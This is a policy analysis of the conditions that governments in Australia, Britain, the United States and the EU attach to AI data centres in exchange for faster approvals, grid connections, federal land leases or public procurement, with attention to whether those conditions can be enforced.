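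Suppose two companies apply in the same month for federal approval of 100 MW sites, and only one has followed the Expectations. If the assessors can start on both applications at once, priority is worth nothing to the company that followed them. If there is a year's backlog, priority could be worth a great deal, because a site of that size holds about 50,000 accelerators, which at $3 an hour each would earn about $1.3 billion a year before costs. The government's leverage comes from its own delays, so a reform that sped up every approval would weaken the incentive to follow the Expectations.

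Priority also loses value as more projects receive it, and if nearly every developer can describe its project as aligned, the queue stays in the same order. Priority in Commonwealth assessments doesn't help with the approvals that state and local governments control. The Australian Government says it is still discussing with them how their approval processes can reflect the Expectations.

Reports in October 2026 said legislation was in preparation. A statute could turn the more concrete expectations into duties, for example by setting a limit on water use. "Put the national interest first" would be harder to turn into a duty, because Parliament would have to define the phrase or give somebody the power to decide what it means.

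Under Australia's Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, the Treasurer can block a foreign purchase that is contrary to the national interest, or allow it on binding conditions. The Act doesn't define "national interest", and the Treasurer decides case by case. The phrase is as vague in the Act as it is in the Expectations, but the Act lets the Treasurer issue orders based on it that the courts will enforce. The Expectations are a policy document, so they cannot create that power.

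### Britain's case for computing at home

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) argues that Britain "cannot rely entirely on infrastructure located overseas" because the health service, defence and other critical services will increasingly rely on AI. It also argues that domestic data centres would give the country more options if computing power became scarce worldwide.

The Treasury estimates that protecting the national interest will require 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. That is about three times the capacity of all the country's data centres today, according to Legal 500, and most of those were not built for AI. At 500 accelerators per megawatt, 6 GW would support about 3 million accelerators, or about 2.3 million if the 6 GW includes power for cooling and other overheads.

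A data centre in Britain doesn't necessarily serve Britain. A foreign company could build one in Wales and rent all of it to a foreign AI developer whose customers are on other continents. It would help somewhat that British law applied to the building, but a hospital that needed computing power in a crisis might be unable to buy any.

Ministers are aware of this. TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Financial Times the government would not let the expansion serve only "foreign firms and foreign billionaires". The government intends to use the Covenant to close the gap by asking for something in return.

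### Five tests

The Treasury encourages all data centres to meet five tests. "Strategic" ones must meet them to qualify for extra government help.

1. On energy, data centres should pay any costs they create for the electricity system, so that households don't. They should also make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request, and support clean power and security of supply.
2. On communities, a strategic site should agree a Local Benefit Plan with the people nearby. The plan should commit to "substantial investment" in things like parks and transport, in proportion to the size of the development.
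3. On the environment, new sites should be designed for a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better. They should limit their use of public water supplies and reuse waste heat where somebody nearby can take it. Strategic sites should report every year on energy, water, emissions and several other measures.
4. On jobs and industry, developers should create local jobs, pay for apprenticeships and favour British suppliers. The government expects the most strategically important sites to make a "meaningful contribution" to British AI hardware.
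5. On security, data centres should provide computing for critical services and cooperate with the government.

The tests differ in how much they could change. The jobs test could have only a limited effect, because large data centres employ few people once they are built. For example, a £10 billion campus planned at Blyth in Northumberland should directly create 400 full-time jobs on the site, according to the House of Commons Library. That is £25 million of investment per job, although construction will temporarily employ more people.

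The Treasury has not said how much counts as "substantial investment". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the payments the government expects renewable energy projects to make to their communities might be a guide. These are £5,000 per MW each year for eligible onshore wind projects and £700 for ground-mounted solar projects. A 100 MW data centre would pay £500,000 a year at the wind rate or £70,000 at the solar rate. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, assumes that a data centre costs £9.5 million per MW to build, or £950 million at that size. A village council might find £500,000 a year substantial, even though it is about 0.05% of the construction cost.

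### The security test

Published accounts agree on most of the security test. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026), also from a law firm, summarises it as secure and resilient access within the UK to computing for critical services and national priorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a small blog's post based on the Covenant's text, adds that those services include the NHS and other public services, and that operators should also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and share relevant information with the government.

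To prepare for emergencies, operators should also work with suppliers on plans for foreseeable disruption and take part in government exercises that test how essential services would get priority, according to ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant*.

The accounts differ on cyber security. ITPro describes the test as meeting current and future cyber resilience standards, while Legal 500 describes it as meeting standards above the baseline. An operator that did only what the law required, even as it changed, might pass under ITPro's description but would fail under Legal 500's. The baseline is also unsettled. Ministers will write the detailed requirements only after the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill passes, so no operator can show before then that it has exceeded them.

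"Access" to computing is even harder to define. It could mean that the operator sells to the NHS on normal terms, puts the NHS first in a shortage, or keeps machines free in case the NHS needs them. Reserving 500 accelerators, 1% of those at a 100 MW site, would mean giving up about $13 million a year at $3 an hour each. Putting the NHS first in a shortage would cost nothing in normal times, but during a shortage the operator would have to take machines away from a paying customer, and its contracts would have to allow this.

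A co-location operator that promised computing to the NHS would be promising something it doesn't own, because the accelerators belong to its tenants. The government could solve this by making the tenants commit to the promise as well, or by accepting a different promise from the operator, such as to keep the power on longest in the halls that serve hospitals.

Exercises could expose this sort of problem before a real emergency. For example, officials could rehearse a week in which drone strikes or a heatwave disable several data centres, and ask the remaining operators to take over the work of three hospital trusts. They might learn that one operator has no spare machines and another has machines that can't run the hospitals' software.

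Under the request to share information, the government could also ask strategic sites how many accelerators they have and who uses them. The Bill as introduced would not make operators declare either. But an operator could interpret "relevant information" to cover almost nothing, and if the government doesn't specify what it wants, a cautious operator will share only what it has already published.

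None of these requests directly addresses the theft of an AI model, although the cyber standards might help, depending on what they turn out to be. The test is mainly about keeping British services running, which is reasonable for a policy motivated by concern about dependence on other countries.

### What a strategic site gains

The main benefit is a faster connection to the electricity grid. According to Legal 500, data centres account for about 73 GW of the demand waiting to connect in Great Britain, across roughly 315 schemes. Peak demand for the whole country was about 45 GW in 2025. Ofgem believes developers will never build many of these projects, which still hold places in the queue.

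Projects have already lost customers because of delays. Microsoft pulled out of a planned £2 billion AI data centre at Loughton in Essex, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s.

To help strategic sites, the government will set up a Ministerial Control Centre. The AI minister will chair it, with support from Treasury and energy ministers. Bot Mutiny and the law firms describe several kinds of help:

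- The government can reserve future grid capacity for a site, or give it capacity that another project has released by leaving the queue.
- It will work with the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans and runs the electricity system, to find places where power may be available before 2030.
- It may help to transfer another data centre's pre-2030 connection contract to a strategic site.
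- "Exceptionally strategic" sites may generate their own power temporarily until the grid connection is ready.

The transfers are the most controversial of these, because rewarding one developer could mean taking a place in the queue from another, which may have paid for that place and borrowed money on the strength of it. The government was more cautious in its response to the consultation on grid connections, published on the same day as the Covenant. It said only that it was considering transfers to strategic AI projects where they would not affect other customers or the design of the network. Legal 500 points out that neither document explains whether the company losing the contract must agree or will be compensated.

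Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner suggests that the government may want tight control over the temporary generators because temporary power could become permanent. A site might then run on its own gas turbines while holding grid capacity that somebody else could use.

### Who decides what is strategic?

The Covenant contains no definition of "strategic", and the government has promised one later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner describe the planned procedure as follows:

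1. A project finds a sponsor, which must be a government department, a devolved government or a mayoral authority.
2. The Connections Accelerator Service, a government scheme for large users of electricity, serves as the route for selecting projects. It will apply criteria in a Strategic Framework Document, which the government has yet to publish.
3. The government publishes a list of the projects it has chosen and directs NESO on how to prioritise them.
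4. NESO and the network companies put the priorities into effect when they next allocate connections. The government wants the new process to be ready by the middle of 2027.

This procedure gets its legal force from the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, which lets the government designate plans that identify strategic projects and change the rules for connecting them. The Covenant has no legal force. The law can therefore compel a network company to help a strategic site, but nothing comparable yet compels the site to meet its commitments in return.

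The sponsor's role makes the procedure less independent than it looks. A mayor who sponsors a data centre wants the investment, and ministers want 6 GW by 2030, so both have reasons to accept a weak promise from a developer that can build quickly. An independent assessor, perhaps the National Cyber Security Centre for the security test, could turn down a popular project more easily.

The 6 GW target is about a twelfth of the 73 GW in the queue, so ministers could reject most applicants and still meet it. In practice they have much less choice, because few projects can be ready by 2030. DC Byte (2026), an industry data company, classes 73% of British data centre capacity as early-stage development.

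### How planning policy could harden some of the tests

The government published the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) on the same day as the Covenant. The statement would guide planning decisions on large data centres in England, and consultation on it closes on 8 January 2027. A cross-party committee of MPs began scrutinising the draft on 4 December, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026), and will hold evidence sessions before recommending changes.

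Local councils normally decide whether somebody may build a data centre. Since January 2026, however, developers have been able to ask a minister to treat a project as nationally significant. *Planning Data Centres In The UK* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Planning Inspectorate then examines the application, typically for six months, and makes a recommendation to a minister, who decides. A successful application results in a development consent order, which can replace several permissions.

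The draft would help to settle which sites count as nationally significant. *Reino Unido impulsa centros de datos estratégicos para IA con condiciones estrictas*, an article on HeadTopics, a Spanish-language news aggregator, reports that the government is consulting on an indicative threshold of 100 MW of IT load. A site that counts as "strategic" for the grid may not count as nationally significant for planning, so a developer may have to meet two sets of criteria.

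If the government adopts the draft, several of the Covenant's tests will become criteria for assessing these applications. Legal 500 mentions credible grid commitments, effects on electricity prices and the 1.3 limit on power usage effectiveness. Councils may also take the statement into account when deciding on smaller sites. A developer could ignore these tests in October 2026, but failing them might count against it at a planning inquiry a year or two later, even if it never asks for help with the grid.

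All three of Legal 500's examples concern energy. Planning inspectors are used to weighing evidence about electricity, noise and traffic, but they would find it harder to assess a site's defences against hackers. Much of the planning process is also public, and an operator could not safely describe those defences at an open hearing. The security test will probably depend more on the grid bargain than on planning policy.

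The draft also limits the effect of the criteria. Under its "presumption of consent", ministers would rarely refuse a project because of harm that remained after the developer had done what it could to reduce it. HeadTopics reports exceptions for unacceptable risks to health, defence or irreplaceable habitats. A developer that scored poorly on one of the Covenant's tests might therefore still get consent, but on stricter terms.

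### What could an auditor check?

An auditor needs a figure, a document or an event to compare with the promise. Some of the British tests provide one, but the Australian security expectation does not.

| Commitment | Could an auditor check it? |
|---|---|
| UK: design for power usage effectiveness of 1.3 | Yes, from the design |
| UK: annual energy and water report | Yes |
| UK: Local Benefit Plan | Its existence, but not whether it is "substantial" |
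| UK: join government exercises | Attendance, but not how useful it was |
| UK: cyber standards above the baseline | Not until the baseline exists |
| UK: secure computing for the NHS | Not without an amount, a price or a deadline |
| UK: meaningful contribution to British AI hardware | Not without a definition |
| Australia: protect data, prepare for threats, limit access | Only against a standard chosen separately |

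Even the clearest commitment, the British limit of 1.3, has a loophole because it applies to a new site's design rather than its operation. A site with 100 MW of IT load that met the limit would draw 130 MW in total. If poor maintenance raised the actual ratio to 1.5, the site would draw 150 MW but would still have passed. The extra 20 MW is enough for a medium-sized data centre. The annual reports should show the difference, but the Covenant sets no penalty for it.

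The measurable tests are mostly about energy and water, because engineers have agreed for years on how to measure both. Security also has audit standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and RAND's list of controls for SL3, and either government could name one. The Foundation for American Innovation found that these standards have limits at AI sites, but an auditor could at least report whether a company had met them.

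### When a promise is broken

An operator might win a grid connection by promising computing for the NHS, then rent every machine to a foreign customer once connected. Bot Mutiny found no penalty in the Covenant for failing a test. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes that the Treasury has not explained when developers must submit evidence, who will assess it or how the government will enforce commitments.

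The government's bargaining power is greatest before it awards the grid connection, when it can choose another project. Once the site is running, the government could in theory threaten to cut its power, but doing so would disrupt any hospitals and banks that were using it. Ministers would almost certainly not do this over a failure to set up a promised apprenticeship scheme, so they need to agree a smaller penalty in advance.

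Ofgem's proposed Data Centre Commitment Fee shows how a financial penalty can work. Projects above 40 MW that connect to or affect the transmission system would have to provide security of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW, or about £24 million to £71 million for a 100 MW project. The developer would get the money back when the site was connected, but would lose it if it abandoned the project or broke the rules. This should discourage companies from reserving power they don't intend to use. But because the security is returned at connection, it can't ensure that the operator keeps promises about what happens afterwards.

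Planning law can also turn a developer's promise into a duty if the promise is written into a development consent order, because breaching the order's terms without a reasonable excuse is a criminal offence. Promises made outside the order may have little force. WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026) cites recent court proceedings over a data centre in Buckinghamshire to illustrate the risk of relying on voluntary environmental commitments instead of a formal assessment and enforceable planning conditions. The developer faced that risk as well as the neighbours, because a court can quash a planning permission that rests on an unsound basis.

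Councils cannot take account of everything a developer promises when they decide a planning application. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a wind turbine in Gloucestershire whose developer had offered part of the turnover to a community fund. The court held that the council should not have considered the offer, because the money had no proper connection with the use of the land. The ruling protects the principle that nobody can buy planning permission. It also means the government may not be able to rely on ordinary planning decisions to enforce all of a Local Benefit Plan, which helps explain why the Treasury attached its tests to grid connections instead.

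The simplest solution for Britain would be a contract between the government and the operator of each strategic site, signed before the site receives its connection. The contract could require the operator to provide a stated amount of computing for the NHS, undergo annual checks and pay for any failure. Singapore achieves a similar result by writing operators' economic promises into their licences.

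In Australia the reward is faster approval, which is even harder to take back because an operator approved six months early has already gained that time. Commonwealth decision-makers can attach binding conditions to some approvals, including those for foreign investment and for projects that affect protected environments. But the conditions have to serve the purposes of those laws, and an environmental approval is poorly suited to regulating who may enter a data hall. A company that breaks its commitments may find officials less helpful when it proposes its next site, but this deters only companies that expect to build again.

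### Do the tests add anything?

Companies can argue that security law already covers the security items. This is largely true of Australian sites that count as critical infrastructure, though not of most training sites there. It will be partly true in Britain once the Bill is in force. But neither country's general security law is designed to guarantee that a hospital can get accelerators during a shortage, which is the British government's most original request.

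Walter Kulvik, a lawyer at Simmons & Simmons, told ITPro that most developers already follow principles similar to the Covenant's, and that big ones already budget for local jobs and infrastructure. He doubted the Covenant would make much difference to them. If he is right, the government could give scarce grid capacity to companies for doing what they had already planned. To avoid this, it would have to ask for something that costs them money, such as reserved computing.

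Kulvik also thought that the Covenant might favour very large sites, because community investment is a small part of their budgets. Smaller developments could find it harder to cover their costs. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner similarly expects a divided market, in which only strategic projects get the government's help. Concentrating capacity in large sites weakens security, because an enemy can cripple a few huge campuses more easily than fifty smaller sites. The government could count dispersal in a project's favour when it defines "strategic", but the published tests don't mention it.

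Critics of the wording include companies that support the policy. DC Byte welcomed the Covenant on condition that the government makes its recommendations clear to developers, since investors want to know when capacity will be available and what they must do to get it. DC Byte expects the tests to raise the cost of each project but reduce the delays and cancellations that local opposition causes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is more worried that the extra demands will drive away investment, which the national interest is supposed to require.

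Local opposition explains much about the Covenant. More than 1,600 people have objected to a 600 MW data centre planned at Auchertool in Scotland, TechRadar reports, and a petition against a 450 MW site in North Wales has over 26,000 signatures. In September the Scottish Parliament backed what amounts to a moratorium on hyperscale sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions, as a cynical view, that the government may have written the Covenant to balance the help it gave developers in other announcements that day. On that reading, "national interest" is partly an argument for residents to accept a data centre they don't want. Parks and apprenticeships might persuade them, but wouldn't make the data centre more secure.

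The governments have a fair case for keeping the tests flexible. Sites differ, and a requirement to reuse heat makes sense beside a housing estate but not on a remote moor. Technology also changes quickly, so a security rule written for the accelerators of 2026 could be out of date by the time a site opens in 2030. The Treasury says it will keep the British tests under review so that the commitments stay proportionate and continue to benefit communities and the country.

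That supports keeping the general policy flexible, but it is a weak reason to leave each company's promise vague. The government could decide case by case what to ask of a remote training site or a data centre beside a hospital, and still set out those requirements in figures before it grants the grid connection. The Strategic Framework Document would be a natural place to require this. Without such a requirement, a developer will be able to meet most of the security test just by asserting that it complies.

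## What has the United States asked of AI data centres on federal land?

Australia offers data centre developers faster approvals, Britain offers faster grid connections, and the United States can also offer federal land. The government owns military bases and former nuclear weapons sites with room for very large data centres, and companies must sign a lease to build on them. In January 2025 President Biden told officials to write security and national-interest terms into those leases, including tests of the AI models in the data centres. President Trump revoked the instruction six months later. The terms the Army published in November 2026 mainly concern electricity, ownership and ordinary cyber security.

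### Rules written into a lease

No general federal law makes a private company protect its model weights or sell its models to the armed forces, but the government can ask for both when it leases out federal land. A company that signs the lease is bound by its terms. Officials can therefore impose rules that Congress has never voted on, though only on companies that choose to rent the land.

The military can lease out land on its bases under section 2667 of Title 10 of the United States Code. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* explains that these leases normally last no more than five years and that the military can revoke them at will. The head of a military department can allow a longer lease, or give up the right to revoke it at will, if that promotes national defence or serves the public interest. A developer that plans to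 spend billions on a building needs both concessions, so the department can ask for a lot in return.

### The terms of January 2025

Executive Order 14141, which Biden signed on 14 January 2025, required the Defense and Energy secretaries each to find at least three sites for "frontier" AI data centres, meaning ones that could train a model about as good as the best of its time. Companies would compete for the leases, and officials would consider each bidder's security plans when choosing. The target was to start construction by the beginning of 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

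Section 4 of the order, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), lists the terms the two departments were to include in the leases.

Companies would have to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, covering everything from the buildings to the model weights. NIST and its AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, would choose the standards. NIST's draft for AI data centres was 18 months away, so the first leases would have had to rely on general standards.

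Companies would also have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute to work together on evaluating models for national-security and other serious risks. This covered any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site. But such memoranda usually record an intention to cooperate and give neither side much to enforce in court. The order also didn't require models to pass a test before release.

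The investor term required companies to report who was investing in the data centre or in the AI models running there, as far as officials needed this to judge security risks. Companies also had to limit the involvement of anyone whom the Defense or Energy secretary considered a security concern. The order named no countries and set no ownership percentage.

The order's most far-reaching requirements concerned government use of the models. Leaseholders would have to help with regular assessments of their models' implications for national security. Where appropriate, they would also have to give the government access to the models for national-security work, on terms "at least no less favorable than current market rates". This probably means the government would pay, but no more than other customers. A developer that objected to military use of its models would have had to build outside these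 federal sites.

Two more terms concerned the wider industry:

- **Small firms.** Biden promised that some of the new capacity would "be committed for use by small businesses and startups", according to the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025). The order itself required only plans for offering them computing that frontier training and the other terms left over. A developer that trained models on every accelerator it had would have owed them nothing.
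- **American chips.** An AI developer would have to buy an "appropriate share" of its most advanced chips, measured by value, from factories in the United States. Alternatively, it could draw up a plan to test and approve such chips for later use. The order left the size of the share to officials.

Developers would also have to pay all project costs, including market rent, and obtain enough new clean power to match the site's electricity use hour by hour.

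The government planned to set the hardware safeguards by regulation rather than in the leases. The Defense Secretary had a year to issue rules protecting the computing hardware at frontier sites on Defense Department land, with penalties for violations. The rules had to include the "high-impact" standards of FedRAMP, the federal cloud security programme, which apply to systems whose compromise could do severe or catastrophic harm. The Energy Department was to impose substantively the same requirements on its own sites, as far as the law allowed.

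### How much officials could leave out

The departments had some leeway in applying these requirements. They had to include the terms only so far as this was consistent with their legal powers and with "national defense, national security, or the public interest, as appropriate". An official could have argued that national security favoured dropping the testing agreement if they feared it would put off the only good bidder. The chip purchase requirement applied only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the instruction to search for sites included the words "if possible".

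The order also bound only companies that signed a contract with one of the two departments. If an investment fund leased the land and rented the finished data halls to an AI developer, the fund could promise that officials would be able to test the models. But the models would belong to its tenant, so the fund would have to write the same promise into its contract with the developer. The chip term had a simpler gap, because it covered only AI developers that both owned and operated their data centre.

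Officials had little chance to use this discretion before the order was revoked, after 190 days. Under the order, winning bidders were due to be chosen by 30 June 2025, but the Energy Department had only named 16 possible sites, in April. Its nuclear security agency did not request proposals for one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina, until September, after the revocation. No signed lease appears to have included the order's terms. If one had, those terms would probably have remained in force after the revocation, because withdrawing an instruction to officials does not cancel a signed contract.

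### What replaced the order

Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 in one sentence of Executive Order 14318, which aims to speed up data centre construction. The new order, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new electrical load for AI. If a fifth of that power goes to cooling and other overheads, the smallest such site would hold about 40,000 accelerators.

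"Qualifying Projects" are eligible for the order's benefits. A project qualifies if it adds more than 100 MW of load, has at least $500 million in committed investment, protects national security, or is designated by one of four cabinet secretaries. A data centre that adds more than 100 MW therefore qualifies without meeting any security standard. The other three criteria matter mainly for related projects, such as power lines and chip factories.

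The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) lists loans, grants and tax incentives as forms of financial support. The order also promises faster permits and environmental reviews, and directs the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make land available. It presumes that federal financial help worth less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger a full environmental review. A lease on a military base is a federal action subject to environmental review law, so a company might get through the process faster by building on private land with a federal loan.

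The new order contains none of the earlier terms on model testing, government access, investors, small firms, American chips or the protection of weights. It makes military leases "subject to security and force protection considerations", which protects the base and its people but not necessarily the AI. The instruction to write hardware rules ended six months before the rules were due. The new order does not forbid the earlier terms, so a department could still put them in a lease.

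### Which projects have gone ahead?

Several projects have advanced since then, but public accounts show more selections and negotiations than signed leases.

| Site | Company chosen | Planned size | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy) | Consortium led by SoftBank | 10 GW | Partnership announced in March 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy) | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Partnership announced in July 2026 |
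| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy) | Amentum | 1 GW | Selected for lease negotiations in July 2026 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle | 1,384 acres | Conditionally selected in March 2026 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne | 1,201 acres | Conditionally selected in March 2026 |

Paducah is a former uranium enrichment plant. The Department of Energy expects the project there to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, according to its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the data centre when the department announced the deal, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The government had therefore chosen a developer before it was publicly known whose models would run there.

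The Paducah site will have up to 2 GW of gas generation, which would have counted as clean under Biden's order only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. The promise that developers will cover their own costs remains in another form. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* quotes a joint statement that the private partners will bear the $100 billion cost and that the arrangement will protect other electricity customers.

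At Savannah River, the NNSA has chosen Amentum but has not awarded a final lease. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* notes that any agreement still depends on permits and on safety and security reviews. Neither MeriTalk nor Rigzone mentions a requirement to protect model weights or to let the government test or access models. A lease could still include such terms, but the public cannot check until the department publishes one.

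The Energy Department has dropped at least one location, Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for now. It promoted two sites there in October 2025 and asked for proposals, but by late August 2026 it was not accepting them and had turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

The Air Force invited bids for five bases in 2025 and later added three sites in Alaska. Most of the military's newer data centre projects still had no formal contract in August 2026, according to 李's article *以土地换算力* on a Chinese financial news site. The Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers* explains that private companies will own the buildings and pay in cash or in kind. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force wants first refusal on its electricity during a grid failure.

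### What the Army wants for its land

The Army has published the most detailed terms. Its first request for proposals covered Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway, with bids due in February 2026, according to SAM Daily (2026), which republishes federal contract notices. DefenseScoop reported that the Army aimed to "maximize" its financial return from 50-year leases. TechRadar's *US Army will host commercial data centers on 'underutilized' base land* adds that the Army would get access to computing power in exchange.

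Carlyle and CyrusOne then won the right to negotiate exclusively for two of the four bases. The Army's announcement on DVIDS, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, projected that the Fort Bliss data centre would begin operating in the fiscal year ending in September 2027. In November 2026, UA.News' *Армія США шукає проєкти електростанцій і дата-центрів для дев’яти баз*, relaying a report by The Hill, described the two deals as still not finalised.

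The Army included the other two bases, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, among nine in a new request dated 19 November 2026, with bids due on 18 January 2027. It will now consider a power plant alone or with a data centre, but not a data centre alone. The inclusion of Fort Hood and Fort Bragg suggests that the first round had not produced an acceptable data centre project at either base, although the Army may simply have decided that it wanted power plants more.

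The main condition is backup power. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026), a project must be able to supply the base within an hour of a grid failure and continue for at least 14 days. The Army will not evaluate a bid that does not meet this requirement, and it prefers projects that can last up to 90 days. New Pentagon rules will require most bases to operate without outside supplies for at least three months, according to Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026). If a project offered only the 14-day minimum, its base would need another power source for about 11 more weeks.

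The new terms overlap with Biden's in some places:

| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Army request, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Standards chosen by NIST, covering model weights | Defence contractors' cyber rules; preference for sites that can handle secret work |
| Investors | Report them; exclude those officials object to | Bidder must be majority American-owned; review for foreign influence |
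| Testing of models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None reported |
| Government access to models | At market rates or better | None reported |
| Computing for small firms | Plan to offer what is left over | None reported |
| Chips | A share made in the United States, or a plan for it | Limits on foreign suppliers, but no American share reported |
| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | Backup power for the base |

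The Army is clearer about ownership than Biden's order. The Energy Department takes a different approach at Portsmouth, a disused uranium site. SoftBank, a Japanese company, leads the consortium there, and $33.3 billion of Japanese money is due to pay for gas power at the site under a trade agreement. A bidder with that ownership would probably fail the Army's test. There may be good reasons to treat an ally's money differently on a working military base than at Portsmouth, but the two departments have not published a common rule.

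Biden's order gave officials a long list of requests to make, but also wide freedom to drop them. The Army makes fewer requests about AI but, according to Holland & Knight, bidders cannot negotiate the substantive terms of its sample lease.

### Data centres for secret work

On the day he signed the permitting order, Trump published *America's AI Action Plan*, which White & Case's *Trump administration issues executive order to streamline data center development* describes as a related report. The plan calls for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, able to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It also recommends that government agencies make wider use of classified computing.

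NIST's draft is the main public progress on the technical standards that the plan called for. The most concrete step on buildings is the Army's order of preference for the nine bases. Its first choice is physically isolated campuses that meet ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms, and can handle Top Secret or "Impact Level 6" work. Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's category for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. The Army's second choice is large commercial AI sites.

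The Army also plans campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data processing and on-site power, 李 reports. Sharing a site could save money on power and guards, but it would bring commercial staff and suppliers closer to secret work. It would also give an enemy the same reason to attack the commercial half that Iran gave for its strike in Bahrain.

These campuses will be hard to finance because the Army will not commit to buying any of the computing. A developer must find its own customers, and for a Top Secret hall those would have to be government agencies or contractors with the right clearances. A developer that builds one without a customer risks owning an expensive hall that ordinary tenants find inconvenient. An advance contract from an intelligence agency would do more for the Action Plan's goal than a preference in a request for bids.

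### What can public land buy?

One argument for setting conditions in these leases is fairness. The government is giving a private company the use of public property, often for decades, so the public can reasonably expect more than rent. Leases also let the government test security rules on a few sites before Congress considers applying them to all AI data centres. New America argues that the United States has mostly treated AI data centres like traditional ones, without separate security requirements, and calls the revocation of Biden's order unfortunate.

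However, the government can't get much in return for land alone. Even at $50,000 an acre, all 3,550 acres at Paducah would be worth less than $180 million, under 0.2% of the project's cost. Developers value such a site because it already has transmission lines, water and roads, which save time, so a term that causes delay can cost them more than the land is worth. Paducah's planned 1.2 GW of computing could support about 600,000 accelerators, which at $3 an hour each would bring in about $1.3 billion a month before costs.

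The fear of driving bidders away also has some basis. National Law Review describes "mixed results" from the military's 2025 requests and says that developers seemed wary of leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and base security when they could build on comparable private land. But *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that an Army call for industry ideas drew 200 proposals. That call also covered manufacturing and other projects, and submitting an idea commits a company to much less than signing a lease does.

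Bidders never had to accept Biden's AI terms, so none of this shows that the terms would have failed. They might have added to the delay, but leasing has still been slow at the sites that went ahead without them, and the obstacles that National Law Review describes would exist on federal land under either president.

A stronger objection is that federal lease terms don't apply to data centres on private land, which include even sites as large as xAI's Colossus 2. A developer that didn't want the government testing its models could build on private land too. Lease terms can protect the government's own sites and perhaps establish good practice, but they can't set a minimum standard for the industry.

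The government may be able to ask for more now than it could in early 2025. About three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area in an August 2026 poll that Cook cites, and National Law Review suggests that bases may offer developers some protection from local land-use rules. If the Army receives several serious bids in January 2027 on non-negotiable terms, it will have evidence that developers will accept strict conditions for a good site. Security standards for model weights would be a sensible first addition to those terms, with a clause requiring leaseholders to impose them on the AI developers that rent the data halls.

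## Who may own, control and supply the computing that public bodies use?

The US Army wants companies that build on its bases to be majority American-owned. The European Union is considering an ownership test for a much larger market, the cloud services that its public bodies buy. Its proposal would also set rules on where a provider's staff work and who controls its software. Other governments intervene when a foreign company tries to buy a data centre or sell equipment to one. The usual term for these policies is "sovereignty", meaning a state's ability to keep data and computing under its own law and out of foreign control.

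### What could a foreign owner do?

Governments worry about foreign owners mainly because another government can give those owners orders. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal demand, even if they store it abroad. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked the legal director of Microsoft France whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but added that this had never happened.

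A government can also force a supplier to stop serving a customer. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it that India had not imposed. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored its service within days. European officials fear that American sanctions could likewise disable a European institution. AP reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped serving the court.

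Europe has few alternatives to non-European cloud providers. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) puts European providers' share of the EU cloud market at 29% in 2017 and 15% in 2022, and the share has not grown since. Three non-European companies hold over 70% of the market. The Commission lists espionage, sabotage and political pressure among the risks. A foreign government could apply that pressure just by threatening to interrupt a service.

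### Where the proposal stands

The Commission published the proposed Act on 3 June 2026. The European Parliament and the Council have an equal say and must both agree to it, according to the Parliament's summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. In Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), the law firm Covington expects the sovereignty rules to be among the most contested in negotiations. Those negotiations had not yet begun in June, and no later decision by either institution has been found.

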